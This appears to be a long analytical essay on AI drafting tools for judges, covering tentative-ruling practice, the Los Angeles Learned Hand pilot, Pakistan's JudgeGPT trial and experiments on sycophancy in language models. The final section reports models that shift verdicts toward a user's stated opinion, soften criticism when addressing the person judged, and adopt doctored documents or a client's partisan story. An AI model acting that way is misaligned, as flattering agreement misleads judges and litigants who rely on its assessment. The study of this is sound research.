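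The Arizona figures have no comparison group, and the rise from 5% to 12% probably means little. By 2002 the court was hearing argument in only 37 cases, presumably the difficult ones, in a year with 1,023 filings. With 34 drafts to compare, the underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 27%. One of the four changed outcomes changed because the US Supreme Court had issued a controlling decision in the meantime. The other two judges had not voted on the draft, so some changes may have come from judges who never agreed with it.

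Better evidence that judges considered the lawyers' arguments comes from Arizona, where at least 17 of the 34 final decisions dealt with points that lawyers had raised at the hearing. One Tucson lawyer described bringing poster boards that compared the draft's wording with that of an insurance contract, to show that the judges had misread a fact. He could make them only because he had seen the draft. The court reversed the draft, and his client won.

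All of these figures come from appeal courts, where three judges decide. Konik's survey of trial courts measured the length of rulings and the notice that parties received, but not how often judges changed their minds. He quotes a 1996 article by Lawrence Siskind, who warned lawyers that "law and motion judges rarely change their minds". Hollenhorst's court, however, reports in its own account of the California Court of Appeal's *Tentative Opinion Program* that its members "do not sense that their deliberations are any less objective" than before. They are no doubt sincere, but anchoring is hard to notice in oneself, and a judge anchored to a draft will also feel that she is weighing the arguments fairly.

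### A notice that discouraged argument

Tentative rulings save time partly because fewer people come to court. Konik reports that attendance fell dramatically in Mendocino County after the judge who hears civil motions began issuing tentative rulings in 2012. Hollenhorst's court cut the time it spent on oral argument by at least half. Much of this is harmless, since a lawyer who reads a sound opinion against her client may sensibly save him the cost of another hearing. But a court that values the time saved may start to discourage people from appearing.

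That happened in the case that became the California Supreme Court's *People v. Pena* (2004). Police had found a kilogram of cocaine at the house where Jose Pena lived, and a jury convicted him. He argued on appeal that they had obtained consent to search while illegally detaining him. Hollenhorst's court sent Pena's lawyer a tentative opinion rejecting the appeal and a notice that it had decided "oral argument will not aid the decision-making process". The lawyer could still request argument within 12 days, but he was not to repeat arguments from his briefs, and the court could impose sanctions if he ignored the notice.

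Pena's lawyer did not ask for oral argument. The court removed the heading "Tentative Opinion" and the references to the trial record, added the judges' names and issued the text as its final decision. The lawyer then complained that the decision misstated facts about the search, and said the notice had deterred him from coming to court to point out the errors. The court refused to rehear the case.

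The California Supreme Court reversed and ordered the lower court to hear argument. It praised tentative opinions, so long as a court is willing to discard the draft if the lawyers show that it is wrong. But the notice suggested that the lower court had already made up its mind. It also left lawyers almost nothing they could safely argue, because appeal courts may ignore points first raised at argument, and the notice forbade repeating points from the briefs.

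The test is sensible but hard to apply because it depends on what the judges are willing to do, which the Supreme Court could judge only from the words of the notice. Hollenhorst's court has since rewritten the notice to say that it is "not unalterably bound" by its draft but is still prepared to rule without argument. The new wording is a real improvement for a nervous lawyer, but she still can't be certain from it how open the judges are.

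The Supreme Court's reasoning does not depend on who wrote the draft, so a tentative ruling written by software would presumably be acceptable if the judge were willing to discard it. But the court approved of judges who study a case and reach their own tentative conclusion, which a judge who skims a generated draft and posts it has not yet done.

### The Los Angeles pilot

The start-up Learned Hand supplies the drafting assistant in the Los Angeles pilot. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys, whose work is much like that of law clerks, have access to it, and that the contract is worth roughly $314,000. The pilot should run into early 2027, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which summarizes a Los Angeles Times story.

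A user uploads the filings, which may run to hundreds of pages. The software, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, identifies the issues and the disputed facts. It can then draft a ruling, using samples of the judge's own writing as a guide. It compares each sentence with the cited source. The Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reports that it also links its output to documents in the case file. The court intends it mainly for civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class-action settlement. Judges must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

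The links should make fabricated citations rare and easy to catch. They also help keep outside facts, like the Dutch judge's figures for solar panels, out of the ruling. But they don't reveal omissions, which were also the main risk in the British tax judge's summaries.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, is more concerned that judges see a proposed result before they have taken a position. He thinks this "greatly influences" them. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, told the Times that a draft becomes "your reference point" even if you do not adopt it. Rob Oftring, the court's spokesman, answered that research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafts without supplanting their independent role. Hochman had already said that clerks' drafts influence judges too.

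Defenders of early drafting said that writing tests the writer's thinking. Roger Traynor, who served on California's Supreme Court, called writing "thinking at its hardest" and found that a tentative view sometimes did not hold up once written down. A judge who edits a draft produced by software gets a written conclusion without that test. But she may also find the draft easier to abandon, because she has less pride in text she did not write.

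A Los Angeles judge who receives a generated draft is in a similar position to the two Tucson judges who received a colleague's draft. They had no stake in defending it, but Hummels noted a danger that they would defer to the colleague who had studied the case most closely. Thompson called appeal rulings that staff wrote and judges barely examined "no judge" opinions. The Los Angeles judge is probably less stubborn about the draft than if she had written it, but more deferential to it, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. If the draft imitates her style, she may regain some of an author's attachment to it.

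If the judge posts the draft as a tentative ruling, the parties will see the reasoning before the hearing, unlike the losing sides in Cartagena and Gelderland. But they may not learn that software wrote it. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require judges to disclose generative AI only when it wrote an entire document. Los Angeles judges must edit every draft from the pilot, so a judge who follows that rule could say that none of these rulings requires disclosure. David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's chief executive, told the Times that state rules require judges to consider disclosure but not to disclose.

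A lawyer can attack bad reasoning in a tentative ruling without knowing whether software drafted it, so not knowing matters less than it would if the draft stayed private. But if she knew that software had drafted the ruling, she would have a good reason to ask at the hearing whether the judge had read the lease or watched the video.

### Whether the pilot involves live cases

The court has given differing accounts of how the judges are using the tool. According to the first reports, in March, they were using it to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings. In a CalMatters article published in May, Slayton similarly said that the six judges and their attorneys mainly used it for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said in the same article that testing took place on motions that judges had already decided, separately from live cases, and that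 the court was "several months, if not years, away" from putting such a tool into use.

Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the court's civil division, agrees with the spokesperson. His April letter, *No 'Horror' here* (Riff, 2026), described a cautious evaluation of a limited support tool. In June he rejected the fear that judges were drafting orders with generative AI, saying "It is not true" (Daily Journal, *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?*, 2026).

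Slayton's and the spokesperson's descriptions could be consistent with Riff's denial if judges are generating practice drafts of tentative rulings on old motions. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and the court refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew that the tool was being tested on their cases. The court could easily have answered that question if no live cases were involved.

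Testing the software on old motions is the right way to start, because it can't harm any litigant. It can show whether the software misstates the record or misses a controlling case, but not whether a draft sways a judge, because a judge has already ruled on those motions. The court's criteria have the same gap. A spokesperson said the court holds the tool to the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards concern the draft itself, so the software could meet all of them without the court knowing whether judges listen less carefully at the hearing after reading it.

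### The case for the tool

Civil litigants in Los Angeles wait a long time for a ruling. Riff blames a shortage of research attorneys for the delay between filing a motion and getting a hearing, according to *Not if, but when*, the Daily Journal's page for a podcast interview with him. In the Daily Journal's *The agentic referee*, a judge who until recently ran a civil department in California writes that the first available date for a motion there was more than four months away. A tenant who needs documents from her landlord to prove her case can't do much while she waits. If software could prepare the file in an afternoon, she would benefit, and that might justify a small risk of anchoring.

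Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand in 2024 after working as a lawyer and federal law clerk, expects the court backlog to grow. People without lawyers can now write lawsuits with ChatGPT, and he told the Times that "the system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started". He doubts courts could hire enough staff to keep up. He calls the tool a "judicial sous chef" and says no technology company, including his own, should make consequential decisions for the public.

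Klapper's best argument is that people can test his software for bias more easily than they can test humans, though he does not claim that it is free of bias. He has a point, because a court could submit the same motion a hundred times with the parties' names changed and compare the drafts, while a clerk would notice the repetition. But when CalMatters published its report, the company had not released any results from its tests for bias and accuracy. Even excellent results would not show how the drafts affect the judges who read them.

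The promised savings also depend partly on judges and staff not doing work they do now. A judge who reads all the filings, forms her own view and then checks the draft line by line will save some typing but not much reading. If she saves much time, she has probably skipped some of the steps that would have let her disagree with the draft.

### Criminal cases, Riverside and later proposals

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The criminal tests would cover motions to suppress evidence, like the one in the traffic-stop example, and requests for relief after conviction. The court was not using the tool in criminal proceedings when the Times reported on it, and Slayton says it will stay in the civil division until the court's leadership is comfortable.

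At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told other judges that the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. According to a judge who was there, the software could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it go forward. That judge feared that courts would treat the output as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and Klapper denied any such plan. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun.

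The usual defence of drafts would be weakest here. Prisoners file these petitions directly with the court, which appoints a lawyer only after it finds some merit in the claim. At the first stage, the petitioner may have nobody who can challenge a draft and no hearing at which to do it. If the judge sticks to a draft denial, the case ends there.

Riverside County's trial court has a much smaller arrangement with Learned Hand, worth $10,000. Seven civil and probate attorneys use the software, mainly to draft research memos for judges. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, says that nobody uses it for tentative rulings and that staff are "kicking the tires". In emails that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed starting with a common civil motion and expanding quickly. The court suggested that any criminal work focus on cases with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences.

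Riverside's trial is narrower, but a memo may influence a judge just as much as a draft ruling. The attorney who prepares the memo may notice what the software missed, a check the judge would lose if she used the tool alone. Konik found that Riverside was among the counties using the 4 p.m. deadline, so if Riverside began using the software for tentative rulings, a generated draft that the judge had edited lightly could become the court's ruling because nobody telephoned in time.

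Riverside's tentative rulings were also among the shortest in Konik's survey, averaging 63 words. Software could add several pages of reasons with little extra work, which would give the losing side much more to argue against. But Konik suggests that longer rulings may lead more people to give up oral argument, either because the reasons persuade them or because the length suggests that the judge has already decided. When software helps draft a ruling, a lawyer can't tell from its length and confident wording how sure the judge is.

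The debate in California has continued since the pilot began. *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026), an August article by a retired Los Angeles judge, raises concerns about judicial independence, transparency and the role of human judgment. According to another critical commentary, in the Daily Journal, Learned Hand now calls its software's output a "first draft" of a tentative ruling or order. The new name is more modest, but the draft still proposes a result.

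*The agentic referee* proposes being more open about the software's role. With the parties' knowledge and consent, AI would propose a result for a limited dispute, such as which documents one side must hand over. Either party could challenge the proposal, and a judge would then decide the disputed issue independently. The parties would know they were arguing against an AI's proposal, which they may not know in the Los Angeles pilot. But the judge would need to study the dispute before reading the proposal. Otherwise she would start from the AI's answer, which is what worries the pilot's critics.

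## Pakistan: a randomised trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and 2.26 million cases were pending in its courts in 2024. Its trial judges therefore have even more reason than those in Los Angeles to want software that saves time. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,559 of them, about half the country's trial judges. The trial measured how much the judges used an AI assistant, what they asked it, how many cases their courts closed and how often the losing parties appealed. It did not record which way a judge leaned before consulting the assistant, so it provides much more evidence about productivity than about confirmation bias.

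A few Pakistani judges had already tried chatbots on their own. *AI in Pakistani courts of law* (Iqbal, 2023) describes a judge in Phalia, Punjab, who used GPT-4 when he refused an injunction in a dispute over a petrol pump.

### JudgeGPT and the three groups

The researchers built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords. It adds the ten best passages to the question before the model answers, and footnotes in the answer link to them. Hidden instructions require the model to cite only cases it has been given, but do not require it to look for authority on the other side. Because the search matches keywords, a judge who asks for precedents for dismissing a claim will tend to get passages about dismissal.

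The largest group, 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT with targeted training. The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over Zoom, with homework, on what the tool does well and how to check its answers. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT with a generic course on technology and law, which did not teach them to use the tool. The remaining 182 took the generic course but did not receive JudgeGPT.

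However, the researchers drew the three groups from two pools of judges. According to the trial's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (October 2024), they first randomised 979 judges to start in either early 2024 or that September, all with the targeted training. Only the 580 judges who signed up later could be assigned to the generic course. The judges who signed up first were more confident in their legal research, rating themselves about 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with about 6.2 for the later group.

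This matters for some of the survey results. Across the whole trial, JudgeGPT with targeted training raised by 13 percentage points the share of judges who said they used AI at least once or twice a week. In the later pool, where judges were randomly assigned to one of all three options, the increase was 8 points (95% interval about −5 to 21).

### What changed

After 40 weeks, judges who took the targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, about four times as many as judges who took the generic course. Some of the extra prompts were homework, since the targeted course set assignments that required AI. But use continued to grow after the lectures ended, so homework can't explain the whole gap. The number of active JudgeGPT users later fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,530 accounts.

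The table gives the main results for JudgeGPT with targeted training. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. "Median exposure" refers to a district where about 20% of the judges were in the group that started in March 2024.

| Outcome | Comparison figure | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per district per year, at median exposure | 29,201 | +1,848 (6.3%) | +1,612 to +2,083 |
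| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, at median exposure | 19.4 | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 |
| How often a language model preferred a judge's later rulings to the earlier ones | 42% | +17 points | 0 to +34 points |
| References to statutes and precedents per ruling | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |

About 55% of the comparison judges, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they used AI for judicial work at least once or twice a week, and detection software classified 15% of the text in their rulings as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges had found on their own.

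The improvement in writing is less certain than the usual confidence interval suggests. The estimate is based on rulings from 259 judges, and in this small sample random assignment only weakly predicted who used the tool, which makes that interval unreliable. A test that allows for this found no clear effect (p about 0.19). The judges also submitted the rulings themselves, through the course, and may have picked their best. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash and Mehmood, 2024), the trial's registration, describes a plan to use random samples from the Academy instead.

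GPT-5-mini compared the rulings, and it might be biased towards prose polished by another GPT model. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of rulings without knowing which came first. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model's choices 71% of the time, so its judgement was about as good as a second lawyer's. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that it was not feasible to have experts assess large numbers of judgments.

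But neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files. Someone who reads only the ruling can tell whether it sets out the evidence clearly, but not whether it leaves out the losing side's best document.

### Can the tool explain 1,848 more cases?

The figure of 1,848 cases comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups, because Pakistan's court statistics cover whole districts and the latest available year was 2024, before the generic courses began. The researchers calculated the share of each district's judges who had started JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share closed more cases that year than their own past record and the national trend would predict. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

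It also gives up part of the benefit of randomisation. The trial randomised which volunteers started first, but not how many judges signed up in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, 16 sign up and 8 are drawn for the first course, so its exposure is 40%. In the other, 4 sign up and 2 are drawn, so its exposure is 10%. The whole difference in exposure comes from how many judges signed up. If the chief judge of the first district also started a campaign to clear old cases in 2024, the results of that campaign would appear in the analysis as an effect of JudgeGPT.

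Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for how many judges had signed up. They also reshuffled the treatment assignments 1,000 times and rarely got an effect as large as the one they reported. This test would address the missing adjustment well if they reshuffled assignments among the judges who had signed up, but they do not say whether they did.

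The year was also unusual in that the number of cases closed nationally rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024, mostly because of criminal cases. The researchers estimate that the 487 judges in the first group closed about 225,000 extra cases, or roughly 14% of that rise. Something else caused the rest, and it may not have affected every district equally.

The effect also looks too large for the amount of use. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month, a gain of a third. From March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first group, its judges sent about 28 prompts each a month on average. Each prompt, including homework and grammar corrections, would on average have to account for more than one extra case. This is possible, because a judge can reuse one good template in dozens of similar orders,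 and the course may have taught other useful habits. But most prompts were requests for information, and it is hard to see how those could have had such an effect.

The appendix also gives the share of treated judges a maximum of 48, when a share can't be higher than 1. It gives a standard deviation of 4.9, while the main text uses 0.20. If the impossible values went into the analysis, a few of them could have a large influence on the result. The estimate stays positive whichever region the researchers leave out, so a single bad entry probably doesn't explain it. But when they use the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, doubling that number adds about 15,000 cases in an average district, while raising the share from 20% to 40% in the main analysis adds 1,848.

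JudgeGPT may still have affected the courts' output. Judges who write faster could well close more cases, and 6.3% is not implausible for a whole district. But the estimate is much less certain than its narrow interval makes it look, because the interval covers only statistical noise.

For about six months in 2024, one randomly chosen group of 487 judges had JudgeGPT while another group of 492 waited for it. The baseline survey had asked every judge how many cases they decided in the previous month. Asking both groups the same question that August would have given a direct estimate of JudgeGPT's effect on the number of cases decided, which would have been a better comparison than one based on district totals. The published follow-up results cover working hours and workload, but not cases decided.

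In the same follow-up answers, trained judges reported no clear change in the time they spent on legal research. If they really resolved a third more cases, as claimed, they spent about a quarter less research time on each. They may have spent less time searching and typing, or read less of what the parties filed.

### What a low appeal rate shows

The appeal rate is the trial's main check on whether faster rulings were worse. It fell by less than 1% at median exposure, and the interval just includes no change. This is mildly reassuring, because some losing parties would presumably have appealed if judges had started signing badly flawed rulings.

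People appeal when they think they can win and can afford to try, and a well-written ruling may persuade them that they would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and that losers appeal 10% of the wrong rulings and 1% of the right ones. That makes 19 appeals, close to the actual rate in Pakistan. Now suppose software makes the rulings more persuasive but also lets more errors through, so that 120 are wrong and losers appeal only 8% of those, and still 1% of the right ones. Appeals fall to about 18, although 20 more people have lost cases they should have won.

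Better reasons could also lead to more appeals by giving a lawyer something specific to attack, so neither a higher nor a lower appeal rate clearly shows whether decisions improved. The rate also depends on the type of case. A judge who uses spare time to close uncontested claims will lower it without deciding any dispute better.

The measure is also unclear. One table note calls it an appeal "balance", which in these court statistics normally means cases still pending. If it counts pending appeals, the rate could fall because judges dealt with appeals faster, even if just as many losing parties appealed.

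The rate at which higher courts reverse rulings would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years to observe. It would also miss errors in cases that the losing party never appealed. To find those errors, independent judges would have to decide a random sample of the same files again without seeing the original rulings.

### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the most useful part of the study for understanding how AI might affect a judge's leaning. The researchers had a language model classify the judges' prompts by task. The table gives average shares across 805 judges, so a judge with three conversations counts as much as one with 300.

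| Task | Average share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open legal question | 40% | Must a plaintiff appear in person when filing a family suit? |
| Improving text | 17% | Fix the grammar in a judgment |
| Writing new text | 15% | Rewrite an order in light of a named precedent |
| Finding sources | 12% | Find a judgment on disputed property locations |
| Deciding the case | 8% | Who should win a dispute between brothers over a family business? |
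| Summarising a document | 4% | Summarise a High Court order |
| Criticising reasoning | 1.5% | Analyse a judgment critically and correct its grammar |

Judges asked JudgeGPT how to decide a case about five times as often as they asked it to criticise reasoning. Requests for criticism are the most likely to expose a weak ruling, but even the published example of one includes a request for grammar corrections. In a separate classification by purpose, judges handed over substantive work in about 18% of conversations, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons with little guidance. In another 17%, they asked JudgeGPT to carry out something they had already settled, and in 4% they asked for feedback on their own work.

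Targeted training moved judges away from asking open legal questions and towards editing and summarising. The course had recommended this because a model is more likely to invent things when answering a general question than when correcting a paragraph it has been given. The training also made judges more likely to decide for themselves and then have the software carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that judges kept control.

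They are probably right about that, and it is a real benefit. But the training reduced the risk of false law by steering judges away from questions whose answers might have changed their minds. This repeats the early American adopters' habit of deciding first. A judge who asks only for grammar corrections gets a ruling that reads better whether or not it is right, and may miss a rule that an open question would have turned up.

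Open questions made up a smaller share of trained judges' prompts, but these judges also used the tool much more. If they sent four times as many prompts and the share of open questions fell by half, they would still have asked twice as many open questions as the other judges. They may therefore have had more chances to learn something unexpected.

Some published prompts show how a judge's leaning can shape a request. One judge asked for precedents for dismissing an injunction application. The paper correctly gives this as an example of "seeking information", but the judge asked for only one side's authorities. Another judge, who had clearly settled on a result and wanted stronger reasons for it, told JudgeGPT to "highlight that the suit of such nature cannot be entertained now". Neither prompt proves bias, because the judge may already have read the cases on the other side. The classification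 has no category for one-sided requests, so it can't show how common they were or whether judges followed them with the opposite question.

The researchers also classified the prompts without looking at JudgeGPT's answers, so they could sort tasks but could not tell whether the software agreed with judges who had revealed a leaning, or whether judges acted on unwelcome answers. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* notes that today's models reason better and invent less than GPT-4, and predicts larger productivity gains from them. A better model could also find more flaws in a ruling, but only if judges ask for them. If they ask it to polish the ruling, it will make the same result more convincing.

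### Did the assistant harden first views?

The trial can't show whether JudgeGPT reinforced judges' tentative rulings, because nobody knows what the judges thought before they opened it. If a judge asked it to draft an order refusing bail and then refused bail, the prompt would look the same whether the judge had decided after a full hearing or before reading the defence's papers.

The paper contains no results on which side won. Its conclusion reports no added gender or religious bias in "case outcomes", but the tests it describes covered only the language of the rulings. Ash and Mehmood had planned to track how often plaintiffs and defendants won, and to match the text of rulings to the chatbot's output. Both analyses would be worth doing, and the second would show how much of a draft ended up in the ruling.

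Win rates could show whether JudgeGPT favours one side in general, for example by making judges more willing to dismiss claims. But confirmation bias could easily leave them unchanged, because it can push different judges in opposite directions. If the assistant made strict judges stricter on bail and lenient judges more lenient, the average could stay the same while the gap between the two groups grew. The researchers should therefore also compare how much similar judges differ with and without the tool.

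The existing logs record when judges logged in, and court files should record when hearings took place. Matching the two could show whether judges usually asked for drafts before or after hearing the parties, but not what they believed at the time.

The trial would need an added arm to find that out. Before a judge could use JudgeGPT on a contested motion, she would record which result she favoured and how confident she was. The program would then assign the case at random to the ordinary assistant, to a version that first gave the best argument against her leaning, or to no assistant. She would record her view again after using the software, and her ruling after the hearing would be the third measurement. If hearings changed fewer results in cases with the ordinary assistant than in cases with none, that would be evidence that the assistant had hardened judges' views.

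Asking judges to write down a leaning could make them more committed to it. To check whether the question had altered the final results, the researchers would need some judges to use each version of the assistant without being asked to record a leaning.

They would also need to know whether the changes were improvements, since an assistant could change many judges' minds by leading them away from correct rulings. A panel of experienced judges could decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the original judge's leaning, the AI's answer or the ruling. The panel would not need to read thousands of judgments, but it would have to read whole files, which is slow. Laboratory studies can record judges' tentative views much more cheaply, but they use invented cases in which nobody's liberty is at stake.

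The trial would have to be large, but it would be possible. In Tucson in 1986, argument changed about 5% of the appeal judges' draft outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 8%, researchers would need about 1,060 cases in each group, and more if one judge's cases tend to turn out alike. The judges in the Pakistani trial reported deciding around 120 cases a month each, so 300 such judges would produce about 3,600 suitable cases a month even if only a tenth were contested.

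## Experiments on whether language models follow the view they are given

The Pakistani trial did not establish whether JudgeGPT agreed with judges who revealed which way they were leaning. Experiments on the software alone can test this by changing only the user's stated opinion and comparing the answers. Few of these experiments involve anything like a contested motion, and most tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

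### The same question with opposite views

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines sycophancy by this comparison, so a model that changes its answer because the user gives a new argument does not count as sycophantic.

They took 500 questions from each of three collections: Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and yes-or-no debate questions. After each question they added a remark favouring one answer or the other, at three levels of certainty, and the model had to reply with one word or letter. Their score for a given answer X is:

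S = log₁₀ (share of X answers when the user favours X ÷ share of X answers when the user opposes X)

A score of zero means the user's opinion made no difference. Suppose a model blames the writer of a Reddit post 66% of the time when the user suggests the writer was wrong, and 20% of the time when the user suggests the opposite. The ratio is 3.3 and S is 0.52. Those percentages are invented, but 0.52 was the average score of Mistral Large 3 on the Reddit posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.13, or a ratio of about 1.35.

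The highest scores need careful reading because the formula adds a millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero. A model that never picks X when the user opposes it therefore gets a very high score. Mistral's peak of 5.97, when comparing answers, means it picked X roughly 93% of the time when the user favored it and never when the user opposed it. If it had resisted the user even once in 500 questions, the score could not have exceeded 2.7.

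The phrasing of a prompt mattered as well as the opinion in it. Confident commands had the strongest effect, and questions usually had little. When comparing answers, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 after a confident command and close to zero after a question. A judge who types "Confirm that the stop was lawful" is therefore probably taking a bigger risk than one who asks whether the stop was lawful.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly, and it made Llama worse. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that considered how the model would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, and if it ignored the user. On the debate questions, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score at the highest level of certainty from 1.40 to 0.02. But it made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users, do so even more, and automatic disagreement is no more useful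 to a judge checking a tentative ruling than automatic agreement.

A real consultation may run to several messages, and models seem to agree with the user more as it goes on. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations with 13 models, in which simulated users argued for or against a position. The share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% during the conversation. Part of the rise may come from models that began neutral and later took a side. But if equal numbers of users argued each way, a model with fixed opinions could match only half of them, so a 71% match would mean many answers followed the user.

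It also seems to matter whether the model is talking to the person it is judging. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of Reddit posts with their replies to the writers. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that had found a writer at fault often didn't say so in their replies. An assistant may similarly withhold criticism from a judge who asks about "my draft", although the experiment didn't include judicial drafts.

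### What an assistant's support is worth

An assistant's agreement is weak evidence if it almost always agrees. Suppose again that a judge is 60% sure she should deny a motion, and that an assistant that has been given her view agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong (these numbers are also invented). Its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 61%, because it multiplies her odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.95/0.90. If she treats its agreement as twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, she doubles her odds to 3 to 1 and becomes 75% sure.

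Asking again makes this worse. Support from three such assistants should raise her confidence only to about 64%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. But if she doubles her odds after each answer, her confidence reaches 92%.

A refusal to support her view would be much more informative. The assistant withholds support 5% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong, so a refusal should halve the odds that she is right, lowering the probability to 43%. She should then lean slightly towards granting the motion. But she would get a refusal in only about 7% of such cases, and a judge who is used to agreement may mistake it for a software error.

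An experienced judge's view is evidence about the law, so the assistant could defensibly give it some weight, as a new clerk sensibly would. But the judge's 60% already includes her own view, so she counts it twice if the assistant's answer includes it too.

### Tests with legal material

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models defer to documents. Despite its title, it does not test how they respond to judges' opinions. The researchers generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with versions in which another model had changed details such as dates or the scope of a rule to point towards a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed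 misleading.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the genuine documents and 14.0% with the altered ones. Random guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model from OpenAI, fell from 53.9% with no documents to 35.7% when only a fifth of the text was false.

The term "sycophancy" fits some of these results poorly, because a careful lawyer who had only a doctored regulation, and no way to look up the original, might make the same mistakes. In a parallel test on medicine, four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, although Molfetta and colleagues present law as more vulnerable than medicine.

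The experiment is most relevant to a judge who uploads a brief that misstates the law. In the Georgia divorce case, a judge adopted fictitious precedents from the husband's lawyer, and a drafting assistant that used the brief without checking it could repeat them. Access to a legal database should reduce this risk if the software compares the brief with the original source. All seven models tested are now old.

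*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a person's opinion. In it, 26 models each played a lawyer who interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a memo. The 461 cases came from published Chinese and American judgments. The client gave a partisan version of events, and a panel of AI models scored each memo against what the court had found.

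GPT-5.5 came first but scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It collected 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in the memo. Zhang and colleagues regard such a gap as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has taken in the client's story without correcting it. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues.

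The gap could also come from limited legal knowledge or from failing to ask the right question. The models did worst with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, and only a little worse with combative clients than with cooperative ones. This suggests that missing information explains much of the gap. A better test of sycophancy would be to have the same model interview the opposing party, then check whether its new memo favored that party instead.

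Unlike these models, a judge also starts with the other side's filings. If she asks an assistant only about her preferred side's brief, the assistant is in roughly the same position as the lawyer in this experiment. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Reasoning can reduce the effect and hide it

Bhalla and Gligorić's models had to answer in one word, so they had no room to reason first. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning. They asked six models a question neutrally, then repeated it with a wrong answer attributed either to the user or to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model that was right at first switched to the suggested wrong answer.

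| Model | User's suggestion, immediate answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, immediate answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

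Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a lot, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up right answers more often when it reasoned. All six models are outdated, so this result may not hold for newer Claude models.

The low figures for o3-mini come from questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. For these, the invented 90% in the example above would be far too pessimistic. Feng and colleagues found that the models followed the suggestion much more often on moral dilemmas and social attitudes, where no answer is demonstrably right. A contested motion can involve both kinds of question. A judge may have to decide whether a precedent exists, which is a matter of fact, and whether 25 minutes was too long to hold a driver, which may be a matter of judgment.

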